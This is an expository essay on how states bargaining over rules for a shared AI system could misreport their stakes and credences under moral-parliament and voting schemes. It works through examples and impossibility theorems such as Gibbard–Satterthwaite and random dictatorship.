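# Strategic misrepresentation of stakes and credences by states bargaining over AI

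## How a moral parliament works and where exaggeration helps a state

Strategic misrepresentation means misstating one's wishes, beliefs or position because one expects a better outcome than the truth would bring. Economists study it in elections, auctions and negotiations. Governments bargaining over advanced artificial intelligence (AI) also have reason to do it. Under several proposals for settling disagreements about values, a party's influence depends on how much it has at stake and how confident it is, and a government knows its own stakes and confidence far better than its partners do.

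Suppose a group of states (countries, represented by their governments) plan to share an AI system and must agree on how freely it may act. Some favour a permissive rule and others a strict one. They disagree partly about facts, such as how fast AI will progress, and partly about values, such as how much weight future generations deserve. A vote with one ballot per state would give equal weight to a state that barely cares and a state that believes its future depends on the result. This makes it appealing to consider each state's stakes and credences as well. A state's stakes are how much better or worse one outcome is than another by its own values. Its credence is its degree of confidence, from 0 to 100%, in a factual claim or a value system.

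Much of the careful work on combining stakes and credence concerns a single person who does not know which moral theory is right. The moral parliament, one device from that work, is modeled on politics. Using it among governments is difficult because its inventors could assume that the delegates were honest, whereas governments may exaggerate.

### One mind, many delegates

In *Moral uncertainty*, the philosopher Nick Bostrom (2009) proposed the moral parliament as a metaphor that seemed roughly right. A person assigns a probability to each of several incompatible moral theories and imagines a parliament in which each theory has delegates in proportion to its probability. The delegates bargain for support on various issues and then vote, and the person does what the parliament decides. In Bostrom's example, someone with 90% credence in egoism and 10% in total utilitarianism, the view that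 one should maximise the sum of everyone's well-being, might give part of their income to research on risks to human survival and otherwise live selfishly, because the few utilitarian delegates give up their influence on everything else to win the issue they care about most.

Newberry and Ord (2021) gave a fuller version in *The Parliamentary Approach to Moral Uncertainty*. Their example is a diner, Kira, who must choose between pork pie, linguine with clams and lentil curry. Her parliament has 100 seats: 40 for a view on which only human welfare counts, 30 for a view that adds the welfare of vertebrates, 10 for a view that adds all animals, and 20 for a flat prohibition on pork. If every delegate voted for a favourite and the largest bloc won, the 40 would have a good chance of getting their pork pie. Newberry and Ord prefer proportional chances voting, in which each option wins with a probability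 equal to its share of the votes, so 40 votes give a 40% chance and a single vote gives 1%. Larger parties then have a reason to bargain with small ones. The delegates who abhor pork have a reason to offer the 40 something in return for dropping it, and the 10 who object to eating clams have a reason to talk the others out of the linguine. Newberry and Ord think the most likely agreement is the curry, which few delegates rank first but none strongly opposes.

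A lottery will occasionally pick an option that nearly everyone rejects. Bostrom proposed a way to avoid this, which Newberry and Ord kept. The delegates negotiate and vote in the belief that a lottery will decide, which keeps them conciliatory, but the person actually takes the option with the most votes.

*Moral Uncertainty, Proportionality and Bargaining* (Kaczmarek, Lloyd and Plant, 2025) replaces the parliament with a market. Each theory has a representative who owns a share of the person's resources equal to the person's credence in that theory, and representatives can make contracts that benefit both sides. When a choice doesn't allow resources to be divided, each representative instead holds a lottery ticket with a chance of deciding equal to that credence. In one of the paper's two versions of this lottery, as in the parliament, the representatives bargain as if the draw were real,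 but the person then takes the option most likely to result from it.

### The assumption of honesty

*Moral Uncertainty* (MacAskill, Bykvist and Ord, 2020) gives the plainest statement of the assumption behind a moral parliament. It argues that resistance to manipulation should not affect the choice of a voting method for moral theories. The person deciding knows which theories she finds plausible and how each rates the options, so stated preferences can't differ from true ones.

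In footnote 11, Newberry and Ord acknowledge that most voting systems give voters an incentive to misrepresent their preferences, as the Gibbard–Satterthwaite theorem shows. They suggest avoiding this problem by stipulation, as they do with the lottery. Later they translate a rival method, maximising expected choiceworthiness, into parliamentary terms. Under this method, a person multiplies each theory's rating of an option by her credence in the theory and adds up the results. The parliamentary equivalent is range voting, where voters score every option and the highest total wins, and Newberry and Ord add that there must be no strategic voting or negotiation. Kaczmarek and colleagues make a similar assumption when they adopt a formula for bargaining in good faith and give each representative exactly the preferences of the theory it represents.

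Someone using a moral parliament for private reflection can reasonably assume that the delegates are honest and believe whatever they are told, because the delegates are imaginary. The same assumptions can't be made about governments.

If states used the hidden switch from lottery to majority, somebody would have to conceal it from the same states that negotiated the voting rule. Newberry and Ord concede that real delegates would see through the deception, at least over time. Once states know that the biggest bloc wins, they have little reason to court small parties, and a bloc with more than half the seats has the absolute power that the deception was meant to take away. The states could instead hold a real lottery, which would keep the incentive to compromise but add risk. If negotiations failed, a state with 5% of the votes would have a one-in-twenty chance of imposing a rule for the shared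 AI that all the others reject.

A treaty requiring honesty would not solve the problem either, because no secretariat can check how much a government values an outcome or how far it doubts its own principles. The secretariat would have to ask, and each government would know how its answer would be used. The original model avoids this difficulty because the credences belong to one person who wants the right decision, whereas states report their own credences and want to win.

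One protection partly carries over. Seats in a moral parliament depend only on credence, so a theory cannot gain influence overall by treating more decisions as momentous. Newberry and Ord count this among the model's advantages, but they also want the parliament to be somewhat sensitive to stakes, because otherwise a mild preference could override a grave objection. Stakes therefore still affect outcomes through bargaining. A designer of rules for states faces the same tradeoff. Rules that respond to declared stakes give states a reason to inflate them, but under rules that ignore stakes, a state for which the decision is vital may lose to one that hardly cares.

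### What a state can misreport

A state's report is what it tells its partners or the officials who apply a rule, whether true or not. Five parts of a report can be false, and different rules are vulnerable to falsehoods in different parts.

The simplest thing a state can misrepresent is its ranking, the order in which it places the options. A state that prefers a moderate rule may claim to prefer a permissive one. A state can also rank the options truthfully but falsify its stakes, the distances between the options, by describing a tolerable second choice as a disaster. Ordinary elections are open only to false rankings, while a method that adds up scores is also open to false stakes.

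A state can misrepresent its credence in values or in facts. A government may be fairly sure of its own value system but privately grant that another state's might be right. Hiding that doubt matters wherever seats are allocated by credence in values. A government can also misstate its credence in facts. Suppose a strict rule is justified only if AI progress is fast. A state that wants the rule for other reasons can announce a 60% chance of fast progress while privately believing the chance is 20%. Misstated credence in values is harder to detect, because events may later expose a pattern of bad forecasts but won't show what a cabinet really thought about the claims of future generations.

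The last item is the fallback, what a state gets if there is no agreement. Kaczmarek and colleagues can stipulate that each imaginary representative falls back on spending its own share as its theory recommends. A real state's fallback depends on its laboratories, chips and allies, and the state has an incentive to exaggerate how good these are, because a party that can easily walk away must be offered more to stay.

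A state can raise its stated expected loss by exaggerating either the probability or the size of the loss. A 10% chance of losing 50 and a 50% chance of losing 10 both contribute 5 to an expected loss. A government that fears being caught with an inflated probability can therefore quote a modest one and inflate the loss instead. Partners who hear only the product will not know which figure to question.

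### Adding up declared stakes

In a small example, states A, B and C must choose a Permissive, Middle or Strict rule for a shared AI. Their true values, on a scale from 0 for each state's worst option to 10 for its best, are as follows.

| | Permissive | Middle | Strict |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | 10 | 6 | 0 |
| B | 0 | 6 | 10 |
| C | 7 | 10 | 0 |
| Total | 17 | 22 | 10 |

The three count equally, and the option with the highest total score wins. If all three score honestly, Middle wins, which C likes best and A and B both find acceptable.

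A would rather have Permissive, which is worth 4 more to it. If nothing limits the scores, A can get it by reporting 16 for Permissive instead of 10. The totals become 23, 22 and 10, and Permissive wins. Measured by their true values, A gains 4, B loses 6 and C loses 3. B can retaliate by reporting 24 for Strict, and C can then outbid them both for Middle. Any state that isn't getting its favourite can get it by reporting a larger number, and since the three favourites differ, at least one state will always have a reason to change its report.

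A version of this problem arises even without misrepresentation, and philosophers call it fanaticism. Cotton-Barratt, MacAskill and Ord (2020), in *Statistical Normalization Methods in Interpersonal and Intertheoretic Comparisons*, imagine someone who is 99.9999% sure of utilitarianism but gives 0.0001% credence to a view that forbids lying unless the lie does as much good as saving 10<sup>100</sup> lives. If she simply weighs each view's ratings by her credence in it, the second view determines almost everything she does about lying, even when a lie would save billions of lives. Among theories, the problem arises only if one of them actually has enormous stakes, but a government can create it just by reporting an enormous figure.

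The natural remedy is to cap scores, as in the range voting that MacAskill and colleagues describe, where scores run from, say, 0 to 10. In the example, a cap stops A from raising its score for Permissive, which is already 10, but not from lowering its score for Middle. If A gives Middle 0 instead of its true score of 6, the totals are 17, 16 and 10, and Permissive wins by a point. A's report looks plausible, since a state could want a permissive rule and be indifferent between the alternatives.

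B can undo this. It expects to get Permissive, which it values at 0, so it raises its own score for Middle from 6 to 10. That brings the totals to 17, 20 and 10, and Middle wins again. C could have achieved the same result by lowering its score for Permissive. No state can now improve its position by changing its report alone. The outcome is the same as if every state had been honest, but the scores no longer reflect what A and B want. Both report that they value Middle and Strict equally, although A actually prefers Middle by 6 points and B prefers Strict by 4. Anyone who later used those scores to decide, for instance, how much to compensate A for a stricter rule would be badly misled.

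Exaggeration under a cap is also risky. Suppose A has misread C, whose true values are 0, 10 and 7, making Strict its second choice. Honest scores would total 10, 22 and 17, and Middle would win. If A again exaggerates by giving Middle 0, the totals become 10, 16 and 17, and the winner is Strict, which A values at 0. Exaggeration is therefore safer, and more tempting, for a state with good intelligence on its partners' positions.

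A second family of remedies rescales the reports after they come in. Philosophers call this normalisation, and they devised it to give each theory equal say when there is no common unit for comparing them. The simplest kind, range normalisation, rescales each party's scores so that its worst option gets one fixed score and its best option gets another, with the same two scores used for every party. If A reports 16, 6 and 0, rescaling to a top score of 10 turns this into 10, 3.75 and 0. Middle then beats Permissive by 19.75 to 17, so A's exaggeration fails, but only because it was too small. If A reports more than 60 for Permissive and leaves its other scores unchanged, its rescaled score for Middle drops below 1 and Permissive wins. This works because, after rescaling, overstating the best option has the same effect as understating the middle one.

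Cotton-Barratt, MacAskill and Ord object that range normalisation favours theories that sort all options into two levels. Their example is Sophie, who has 1% credence in an absolute ban on lying and 99% in a form of utilitarianism whose values run from ten billion happy lives to ten billion lives of agony. Equalising the ranges makes a lie as bad on the absolutist view as the ten billion lives of agony are on the utilitarian one, so Sophie may not lie to a murderer at the door to save her family. They do not discuss strategy, but their objection bears directly on it. A cap on scores pushes a state that wants to exaggerate towards a two-level report, with 10 for one option and 0 for the rest, so range normalisation gives extra weight to the kind of report that least deserves it.

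They argue instead, tentatively, for equalising the variance, which measures how widely scores spread around their average. This means subtracting the average from each score and dividing by the standard deviation, the square root of the variance. The two-level report 10, 0, 0 has a greater variance than A's true 10, 6, 0, so the division shrinks it more. In the example, this is just enough to keep Middle ahead. If B and C are honest and A gives Middle 0, the normalised totals are 0.49 for Middle and 0.43 for Permissive. No report that keeps A's true order of preference would make Permissive win.

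A can still win by pretending to prefer the Strict rule to the Middle one. If it reports 10 for Permissive, 0 for Middle and 5 for Strict, Permissive comes out at 0.25 and Middle at −0.03. Even a 1 for Strict would have been enough. But the better normalisation makes manipulation riskier, because A must now lie about its ranking and add support to the outcome it likes least, which will hurt A if it has misjudged the others.

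All these calculations normalise within a single decision. Cotton-Barratt, MacAskill and Ord would rather normalise across all the decisions a person might face, because the narrower method treats every decision as equally important to every theory. Their refinement is reasonable, though laborious, for one reflective person, but it would give states something else to lie about. Each government could claim that the present decision is one of the few that matter to it, and understate its interest in others that may never come to a vote.

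A cleverer rescaling would not fully solve the problem of exaggeration. *Intertheoretic utility comparison*, a post from the same line of research, notes that no normalisation is immune to lying if it leads to Pareto-efficient outcomes (where no party can be made better off without making another worse off) and does not make one party a dictator.

It is less certain how far states would exaggerate. Núñez and Laslier's *Overstating* (2010) showed that in large elections with several candidates, strategic voters overstate the intensity of their preferences so much that quite different voting rules have the same possible results. Their *Preference Intensity Representation* (2014) gave a general condition for this equivalence among rules that add up scores, and noted that the equivalence does not hold for small electorates. A negotiation over AI might involve only a handful of parties, who need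 not always go to the extreme. For instance, A can win under the cap with any score for Middle below 1. But finer scales would not help much either, since Núñez and Laslier found that offering voters more grades hardly changes which candidates can win when the electorate is small.

### Averaging declared credences

A state that exaggerates its stakes seems greedy for its favourite outcome. Exaggerated credence is a more awkward case, because even governments that are sincerely uncertain are tempted to overstate their confidence.

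Suppose a moral parliament divides its seats between the values of two states, A and B, according to the average of the credences they report. A is 60% confident in its own values, and B gives A's values a 10% chance of being right. If both report honestly, A's values receive 35% of the seats. Suppose also that each state wants the division of seats to match its own credence. A would then want its values to have 60% of the seats and would think it wrong for them to have 80% or more.

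If A reports 60%, it gets 35%, which is 25 points less than it believes is right. If it reports 100%, the average rises to 55%, only 5 points short. Falsely claiming certainty therefore brings the result closer to what A believes is right, even taking its doubts into account. A government that cared only about advancing its own values would report 100% anyway, but here a scrupulous government also has reason to do so.

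B now has a reason to misreport too, because it thinks A's values deserve 10% of the seats and they are getting 55%. B can lower their share to 50% by reporting 0%. Neither state can then move the result further in its favor, because both are reporting the most extreme figure available. The final share is 15 points above the honest average of 35%, which puts it 15 points closer to A's true view of 60% and 15 points further from B's 10%.

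Renault and Trannoy (2011), in *Assessing the Extent of Strategic Manipulation*, give a general theory of such averages for voters who each report a number between 0 and 1. A voter compares the result it wants with what the other reports already contribute. If the shortfall is more than the voter's own weight can make up, its best report is 1. If the other reports already contribute more than the result it wants, its best report is 0. Otherwise, it reports the number that brings the average exactly to that result. In the example, B's honest 10% contributes 5 points at half weight. A wants 60 but can add at most 50, so it reports 100%. Renault and Trannoy also give a formula for the average that results when every voter does this, and each set of preferences has only one such average. For two equally weighted voters, it is the median of 50% and the two voters' ideal results.

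Under that formula, whenever one state's ideal is above 50% and the other's is below, the outcome is 50%, whatever their actual credences. States at 60% and 40% nearly agree, yet they end up reporting 100% and 0% and receive the same division of seats as states whose ideals really are 100% and 0%. In this example the even split equals the average of their honest reports, so neither state loses seats. But the parliament was supposed to give more influence to views held with more confidence, and here it doesn't.

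Renault and Trannoy calculate that in a large population strategic reporting shifts the average by at most about 0.21 on the scale from 0 to 1. They give the example of French firms, which pay a training tax and may decide how to divide it among schools and training programmes, so that the overall division is a weighted average of the firms' choices. As the theory predicts, a firm, especially a small one, typically gives everything to a single institution. They also cite a 2010 experiment by Marchese and Montefiori, which found no strong misrepresentation and results somewhere between the honest and the fully strategic. But laboratory subjects have minutes to think and little to lose, while a foreign ministry preparing for a negotiation over AI has months and a staff, so I would not take much reassurance about governments from the experiment. Using the median of the reports instead of the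 mean would remove the motive for exaggeration described here, but it would also ignore how far apart the reports are.

### Bluffing over the price of a vote

Both problems arise because a formula uses the states' numbers. A parliament could try to avoid them by fixing the seats in advance, asking for no numbers and letting the delegates bargain. Bostrom had something close to this in mind, and a small party in his parliament protects what matters most to it by trading votes. Newberry and Ord likewise let delegates exchange votes on one motion for votes on another and use their bargaining power where they see the highest stakes. But the terms of a trade still depend on what each side believes the other is giving up.

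Suppose A and B have 50 seats each and disagree on two motions, one about how much computing power the shared AI may use and one about inspections. The parliament uses proportional chances voting, so without a deal each state has an even chance of winning each motion. Winning on computing power is worth 10 to each state, while winning on inspections is worth 6 to B and 2 to A.

A and B can both gain by trading votes. If A casts its 50 votes on inspections for B's side, B's chance of winning that motion rises from 50% to 100%, so B gains 3 and A loses 1. In return, B can cast some of its votes on computing power for A's side. Each of these votes raises A's chance of winning that motion by 1 percentage point, so A gains 0.1 and B loses 0.1. A therefore needs more than 10 votes to come out ahead, and B comes out ahead if it gives fewer than 30. If they are frank with each other and split the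 difference, B gives 20 votes and each side gains 1 overall.

Now suppose A claims that inspections matter to it twice as much as they do, at 4 instead of 2. A would then appear to lose 2 by giving way, and would seem to need at least 20 votes. Splitting the difference between 20 and 30 gives 25, so A's true gain rises to 1.5 and B's falls to 0.5. A has broken no rules and asked for no extra seats. It has only presented a minor concession as a major one, perhaps by citing sovereignty or a difficult parliament at home, and B can't easily tell how much the concession really matters to A.

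B can bluff too, by claiming that winning on inspections is worth 4 to it rather than 6. The most it would then seem able to offer is 20 votes. If both states bluff in this way, A's stated minimum and B's stated maximum are both 20, and they reach the same deal they would have reached honestly. But any further bluffing would prevent a deal. If A had claimed that inspections were worth 5 to it, its stated minimum would have been 25 votes, above B's stated maximum of 20, and the two states would have missed a deal that benefits both.

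## Why voting rules cannot guarantee honest rankings and stakes

Each of the rules tried so far gave some state a reason to misreport. Caps and rescaling only changed which false reports helped a state, and vote trading led states to bluff about the terms they would accept instead of giving false scores. Proofs from the 1970s show that no voting rule can remove every reason to misreport, unless the states accept a dictator, a lottery or a choice of only two outcomes.

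The standard in these proofs is strategyproofness, which a rule meets if no party can ever gain by a false report, whatever the others report. This is demanding, because a rule fails if even one state would gain in one situation. But it would suit governments well. A state voting under such a rule would need no intelligence about its partners, and they could treat its ballot as honest.

### The Gibbard–Satterthwaite theorem

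If a voting rule picks a single option from ranked ballots without using chance, then either some party can manipulate it, or one party always gets its favourite among the possible outcomes, or there are at most two possible outcomes. Gibbard (1973), in *Manipulation of Voting Schemes*, and Satterthwaite (1974), in *Strategy-Proofness and Arrow's Conditions*, reached this result independently and by different routes. Gibbard (1977), in *Manipulation of Schemes that Mix Voting with Chance*, later stated it precisely.

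Only outcomes that can actually occur count toward the number of outcomes, as Endriss (2019) points out in *Strategic Manipulation in Voting*. The theorem does not apply to a ballot listing ten rules for a shared AI if only two of them could ever win. The parties may hold and submit any ranking. "Without chance" means that the same ballots always produce the same winner, so the rule must include a fixed way of breaking ties. A dictator is a party whose highest-ranked possible outcome always wins under the rule, even if that party has no other power.

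Gibbard's original proof covers more than ranked ballots. It concerns game forms, which are procedures where parties choose moves that together determine an outcome. If a game form involves no chance, has three or more possible outcomes, and gives every party, whatever its preferences, a move that is best for it whatever the others do, then it has a dictator. Score ballots, successive rounds of voting and formal exchanges of offers are all game forms, so no adjustment to the caps and rescalings in the previous section could have made them strategyproof without creating a dictator.

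### Why only a dictator is left

Most of the argument appears in the case of two states. This version draws on Sen's *Another direct proof of the Gibbard–Satterthwaite Theorem* (2001) and Shah's lecture slides, *Voting II*. Suppose states A and B use a strategyproof voting rule to choose a Permissive, Middle or Strict rule, and each option can win under some pair of ballots.

An option that both states rank first must then win. If Middle wins under some set of ballots, it still wins after A moves it to the top of its ballot. Otherwise, if A's true ranking matched the new ballot, A could get its favourite by submitting the old one. By the same reasoning, Middle still wins after B also moves it to the top.

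Next, when the two favourites differ, one of them must win. Suppose A ranks Permissive first and B ranks Strict first, but Middle wins. Changing one ballot at a time leads to a contradiction.

| | A's ballot | B's ballot | Winner |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Original | Original | Middle |
| 2 | Original | Strict, Permissive, Middle | Permissive |
| 3 | Permissive, Strict, Middle | Strict, Permissive, Middle | Permissive |
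| 4 | Permissive, Strict, Middle | Original | Permissive |

In row 2, Strict can't win, or B would have gained by switching from its original ballot. Middle can't win either, because B now prefers Permissive to Middle and could get Permissive by joining A in ranking it first. So Permissive wins. In row 3, Permissive must still win, or A could get it back by returning to its original ballot. In row 4, Strict can't win, or B would have gained by switching from its row 3 ballot. Middle can't win either, because A now prefers Strict to Middle and could get Strict by joining B in ranking it first. So Permissive wins again. But then A could have replaced Middle with Permissive, its favourite, in row 1 by submitting its row 4 ballot, so the rule is not strategyproof.

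This step already shows that a strategyproof rule without chance can't choose a compromise that is neither state's favourite, however much both states like it. Such a compromise is the outcome a negotiator would most like to reach.

We must still show that the same state always prevails. In row 3, each state ranks the other's favourite second. If Permissive wins there, it must also win when B moves it to last place, because one of the two favourites must still win, and if Strict won, B would have gained by the move. B now prefers every other result, so no ballot from B can produce one. The order of A's lower choices doesn't matter either, since A could always return to its original ballot. A therefore controls Permissive, meaning that A gets Permissive whenever A ranks it first. If Strict had won in row 3, B would have controlled Strict.

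The same reasoning applies to every pair of different favourites, so either A controls its favourite or B controls its own. Since A controls Permissive, B can't control Strict, because if A ranked Permissive first and B ranked Strict first, both would have to win. Now suppose A ranks Middle first and B ranks Strict first. B doesn't control Strict, so A must control Middle. B can't control Middle either, because that would conflict with A's control of Permissive. The same argument, with A ranking Strict first and B ranking Middle first, then shows that A controls Strict. A therefore controls all three options, which makes it a dictator.

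The last step needs a third option. If the only choices are Permissive and Strict, a rule that adopts Strict only when both states want it lets either state force Permissive on its own. That rule is strategyproof and has no dictator.

Sen extends the result to more states by treating two of them as a bloc that always casts identical ballots. The group then has one fewer voter, so it must have a dictator. If the dictator is a state outside the bloc, it remains the dictator when the two members vote separately. If the dictator is the bloc, one of its members must be the dictator when they vote separately. Which one can't depend on the other states' ballots, because one of those states could then gain by changing its ballot to change who decides.

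### Letting chance decide

Breaking ties at random may remove the incentive to lie. Suppose the states in the three-state example use the Borda count, giving 2 points to their first choice, 1 to their second and 0 to their third. Honest ballots give Permissive 3 points, Middle 4 and Strict 2, so Middle wins. If A moves Middle to last place, all three options tie on 3. If the rule breaks ties in favour of Permissive, lying raises A's payoff by 4. If it uses a fair draw, A's expected payoff is 5.33, less than the 6 it would get from Middle, so it has no reason to lie.

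Gibbard argued in 1973 that the method of breaking ties is part of the voting rule, so a rule that breaks ties at random produces lotteries. Whether a lie helps a voter then depends on the voter's stakes as well as their ranking. If A valued Middle at 4 instead of 6, the same lie would raise A's expected value from 4 to 4.67.

Gibbard's 1977 paper covers every rule that turns ranked ballots into a lottery. He counts such a rule as strategyproof only if no party could raise its expected value by submitting a false ranking, whatever its stakes. He gives three examples and calls them unattractive. The first draws a ballot at random and adopts its first choice. The second draws two options at random and takes a majority vote between them, using the ballots already collected. A party that ranks those two falsely can change the result only from the option it prefers to the other one. The third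 tosses a coin to choose between these two methods.

Gibbard proved that every strategyproof rule of this kind is a probability mixture of one-party rules, under which a single ballot determines the outcome, and two-option rules, under which only a fixed pair of options can ever win. His main theorem assumes that the parties are never indifferent. If they can be, a dictator that is indifferent between its top options can leave the choice to a second party, whom Gibbard calls the "prime henchman", and nobody gains by lying. This exception is small, because such a rule still behaves like one of the mixtures whenever the parties have strict preferences.

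In the three-state example, the two-option part gives a result the states could reasonably accept. Middle beats both of the other options by two votes to one, and Permissive beats Strict, so drawing a pair at random gives Middle a two-thirds chance and Permissive one third. But if all three states ranked Middle first, the draw would still leave it out a third of the time, and they would have to adopt an option that all of them liked less.

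Adding a clause that adopts any unanimous favourite doesn't fix this problem. Suppose A values Permissive at 10, Middle at 9 and Strict at 0, while B and C both rank Middle first and Strict second. If all three vote honestly, Middle has a two-thirds chance of winning and Strict has one third, which gives A an expected value of 6. If A instead claimed Middle as its favourite, the clause would adopt Middle and A would get 9.

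Suppose there are at least three options and a strategyproof rule never adopts one that every party ranks below some other option. The rule must then be a random dictatorship, which draws one party with fixed probabilities and adopts that party's favourite. Gibbard credits Hugo Sonnenschein with this general result. Gibbard (1978), in *Straightforwardness of Game Forms with Lotteries as Outcomes*, extended the analysis from ranked ballots to any procedure with finitely many options, parties and moves, which includes scoring options from 0 to 10 in whole points.

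### Reporting stakes as well as rankings

The states also cannot solve the problem by reporting their exact stakes and using a lottery in which the chance of Middle rises with the value they place on it. Aanund Hylland proved this in an unpublished 1980 paper, and *Strategy-proof Cardinal Decision Schemes* (Dutta, Peters and Sen, 2005) gives a simpler proof. Each party reports a value for every option, from 0 for its worst to 1 for its best, and the rule turns the reports into a lottery. With at least three options, any strategyproof rule under which an option that everyone likes best is certain to win must be a random dictatorship, which makes no use of the reported stakes.

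The last part of the proof shows why a compromise can't have even a small chance of being chosen. Take two states, A and B, with equal influence. Dutta and colleagues first establish that if A likes Middle best and B likes Strict best, with Middle a very close second for B, each favourite gets a chance of almost exactly 50%. Now suppose that A likes Permissive best and B likes Strict best, that Middle is a very close second for both, and that the rule gives Middle a 20% chance and the two extremes 40% each. If A's true favourite were instead Middle, with Permissive a very close second and Strict worth nothing to it, an honest report would give it about a 50% chance of Middle and a 50% chance of Strict. Claiming that Permissive was its favourite, with Middle a very close second, would raise its chance of getting one of the two options it likes to 60%.

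To remove that temptation, Permissive and Middle together must have at most a 50% chance. The corresponding argument for B limits Strict and Middle together to 50%. The two limits add up to 100% and count Middle twice. Since the chances of the three options already total 100%, Middle's chance must be zero.

Bahel and Sprumont (2020), in *Strategyproof Choice of Social Acts*, found the same obstacle in a model where the outcome can depend on an uncertain event, such as which horse wins a race. Suppose two parties have opposite favourites, and each values its favourite at 1, a compromise at 0.99 and its worst option at 0. Whichever horse wins, no strategyproof rule that respects unanimity can choose the compromise.

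Dutta and colleagues found a narrow exception. If true stakes come only in coarse steps, no state can value the compromise only slightly less than its favourite, so the argument above no longer applies. In their two-party example, steps of an eighth of the full range allow the compromise a chance of at most one in nine, and this limit shrinks towards zero as the steps get finer. The exception requires the stakes themselves to be coarse, not just the ballot, and there is no reason to think that governments' stakes are.

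### The cost of an honest lottery

Random dictatorship is easy to run, and it treats the states equally if each is equally likely to be the dictator. But it ignores any agreement on a second choice. Dutta and colleagues imagine 1,000 people who each have a different favourite but share the same second choice, which random dictatorship would never select.

The three-state example shows the loss in numbers. With equal chances, A's draw brings Permissive, B's brings Strict and C's brings Middle.

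| Expected value to | A | B | C |
|---|---|---|---|
| Middle for certain | 6 | 6 | 10 |
| Random dictatorship | 5.33 | 5.33 | 5.67 |
| Random pair, then majority vote | 7.33 | 4 | 9 |

All three states would be better off with Middle for certain than with random dictatorship. C, whose favourite is Middle, loses most because the draw picks another state two times out of three. A and B each face a one-in-three chance of the outcome they value at 0, a risk that governments would take seriously but that the expected values do not show.

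The problem extends beyond this example. Gibbard proved that if a strategyproof rule for ranked ballots always produces a lottery that no other lottery would improve on for everyone, then one fixed party is the dictator. His proof uses a compromise much like Middle. If the dictator is instead drawn at random from several parties, each of them has only a chance of getting its favourite, and one can always imagine a compromise that every party values more than its chance. Aziz, Brandt and Brill, in *On the Tradeoff between Economic Efficiency and Strategyproofness in Randomized Social Choice*, found that efficiency and strategyproofness still conflict to some extent under different assumptions about how parties compare lotteries.

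The states could instead give up the guarantee that a unanimous favourite wins. *Strategy-proof probabilistic rules for expected utility maximizers* describes a large class of strategyproof rules that this would allow, including votes between two fixed lotteries. For example, A, B and C could vote by majority between Middle for certain and a coin toss between Permissive and Strict. A state whose favourite is at one extreme and whose worst option is at the other should vote for Middle if it values Middle above 5, so its honest vote reveals something about its stakes. All three states vote for Middle, so Middle wins.

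This rule succeeds because whoever wrote it guessed correctly where the compromise lay. If all three states later came to prefer Permissive, they could get at most an even chance of it. The states would also have to negotiate over which two lotteries to put on the ballot, and each would have a reason to misrepresent itself then.

### Negotiating before the draw

Proportional chances voting, the method that Newberry and Ord prefer for the moral parliament, is random dictatorship if nobody negotiates. Suppose each of the three states has 10 votes. Each vote has a one-in-thirty chance of deciding the outcome, so a state that moves a vote away from its favourite option lowers its chance of getting that option and gains no chance of anything better. This is true whatever the others do, so every state votes honestly.

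Newberry and Ord acknowledge the similarity but reject the name "random dictator", because their delegates bargain first and may vote for a compromise. This bargaining can lead to Middle. If A and B move all their votes to Middle, each gains 0.67 over the draw, and C gains 4.33. But the deal depends on how much each state says it values the compromise, and the rule protects against lying only in the vote itself.

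Suppose A claims to value Middle at 5 instead of 6, which would make Middle no better for A than the draw. A therefore offers only 7 of its votes and keeps 3 for Permissive, which gives Permissive a 10% chance. B would still get 5.4, slightly more than from the draw, so it has reason to accept. A's true value rises from 6 to 6.4, while B loses 0.6 and C loses 0.3 compared with the honest deal. If B makes the same claim and keeps 3 votes for Strict, A and B get 5.8 each and C gets 8.7, so all three do worse than if A and B had been honest.

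A larger bluff could destroy the agreement. If A claimed to value Middle at only 3, it would have to insist on keeping at least 6 votes to seem better off than with the draw. B gains only if A keeps 3 or fewer, so if A kept up the bluff, the draw would go ahead and every state would lose. The deal also needs open ballots, because a state that had promised votes to Middle would gain by secretly casting them for its favourite.

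*Efficient compromising* (Börgers and Postl, 2009) studies this temptation with two parties whose rankings are known and exactly opposed, but each party alone knows how much it values the middle option. The paper uses the example of partners choosing a restaurant, and asks whether they will inevitably pretend to like the compromise less than they do. In this model, no rule both elicits the true values and always picks the efficient option, which is the compromise whenever its weighted total value exceeds that of either favourite. Hidden stakes are therefore enough to cause the problem, even when the parties know each other's rankings.

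Negotiation can still be worthwhile. *Robust mechanism design and dominant strategy voting rules* (Börgers and Smith, 2014) shows that all parties can do better than under random dictatorship if the designer allows rules under which a voter's best ballot depends on its beliefs about the others. The example above fits this pattern, since every state was better off than with the draw even after the two smaller bluffs. For governments that can verify each other's votes, some bluffing over Middle looks better than a one-in-three chance of disaster.

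### Ways around the theorem

If the states face only two options, majority voting is strategyproof, since a vote for the option a state likes less can only help that option. Dasgupta and Maskin show that majority rule is the only voting rule that combines strategyproofness with several other conditions, including equal treatment of voters and of options. Majority voting would work well for a yes-or-no decision on a finished text, provided the states accept that it does not measure how much each state has at stake.

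States cannot guarantee honest voting by breaking a larger choice into pairs. Suppose A ranks Permissive first, then Middle, then Strict; B ranks Middle, Strict, Permissive; and C ranks Strict, Permissive, Middle. They vote first between Permissive and Middle, and then between the winner and Strict. If everyone votes honestly, Permissive wins the first round but loses the second to Strict, A's worst option. A does better by voting for Middle in the first round, because Middle then wins both rounds. Negotiating privately over which two options reach the ballot doesn't help either, because the negotiation and the vote together form a procedure with three possible outcomes, so Gibbard's 1973 theorem applies to it.

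Separate yes-or-no votes on each issue are more promising. They are strategyproof if each state's view on one issue, such as inspections, never depends on the outcome of the others. But governments often see issues as linked. For example, a state may accept a generous limit on computing power only if there are inspections. And if states trade votes across issues, as a moral parliament encourages, they return to bluffing about what they would accept in exchange for their votes.

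Another possibility is that some rankings never occur. In the three-state example, the options lie on a line from Permissive to Strict, and no state ranks Middle last. When preferences are single-peaked like this, choosing the median favourite, here Middle, is strategyproof. A later section covers what such rules can achieve when states divide an amount.

However, the restriction has to hold quite strictly. Sen observes that his proof doesn't need every ranking to be possible, only that for any two options, some admissible ranking puts one first and the other second. A government might well prefer Permissive, then Strict, then Middle, if it thought that a half-measure would bring the burdens of regulation without the safety. Banning that ranking would leave the government with no honest ballot to cast. The restriction is therefore useful for setting a single quantity, such as a ceiling on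 computing power, but much less useful for choosing between whole packages of rules.

Quantitative versions of the theorem weaken the objection that strategyproofness is too strict a standard because a voting rule could fail it only in rare cases. In 2008 Friedgut, Kalai and Nisan proved that, with three options and a rule that treats them alike and is far from a dictatorship, a random false ballot by a random voter succeeds with non-negligible probability. Mossel and Rácz later proved that, for three or more options, opportunities to manipulate can't be extremely rare unless the rule is close to one that nobody can manipulate. Their lower bound falls as the numbers of voters and options grow, so these opportunities could be rarer in large elections.

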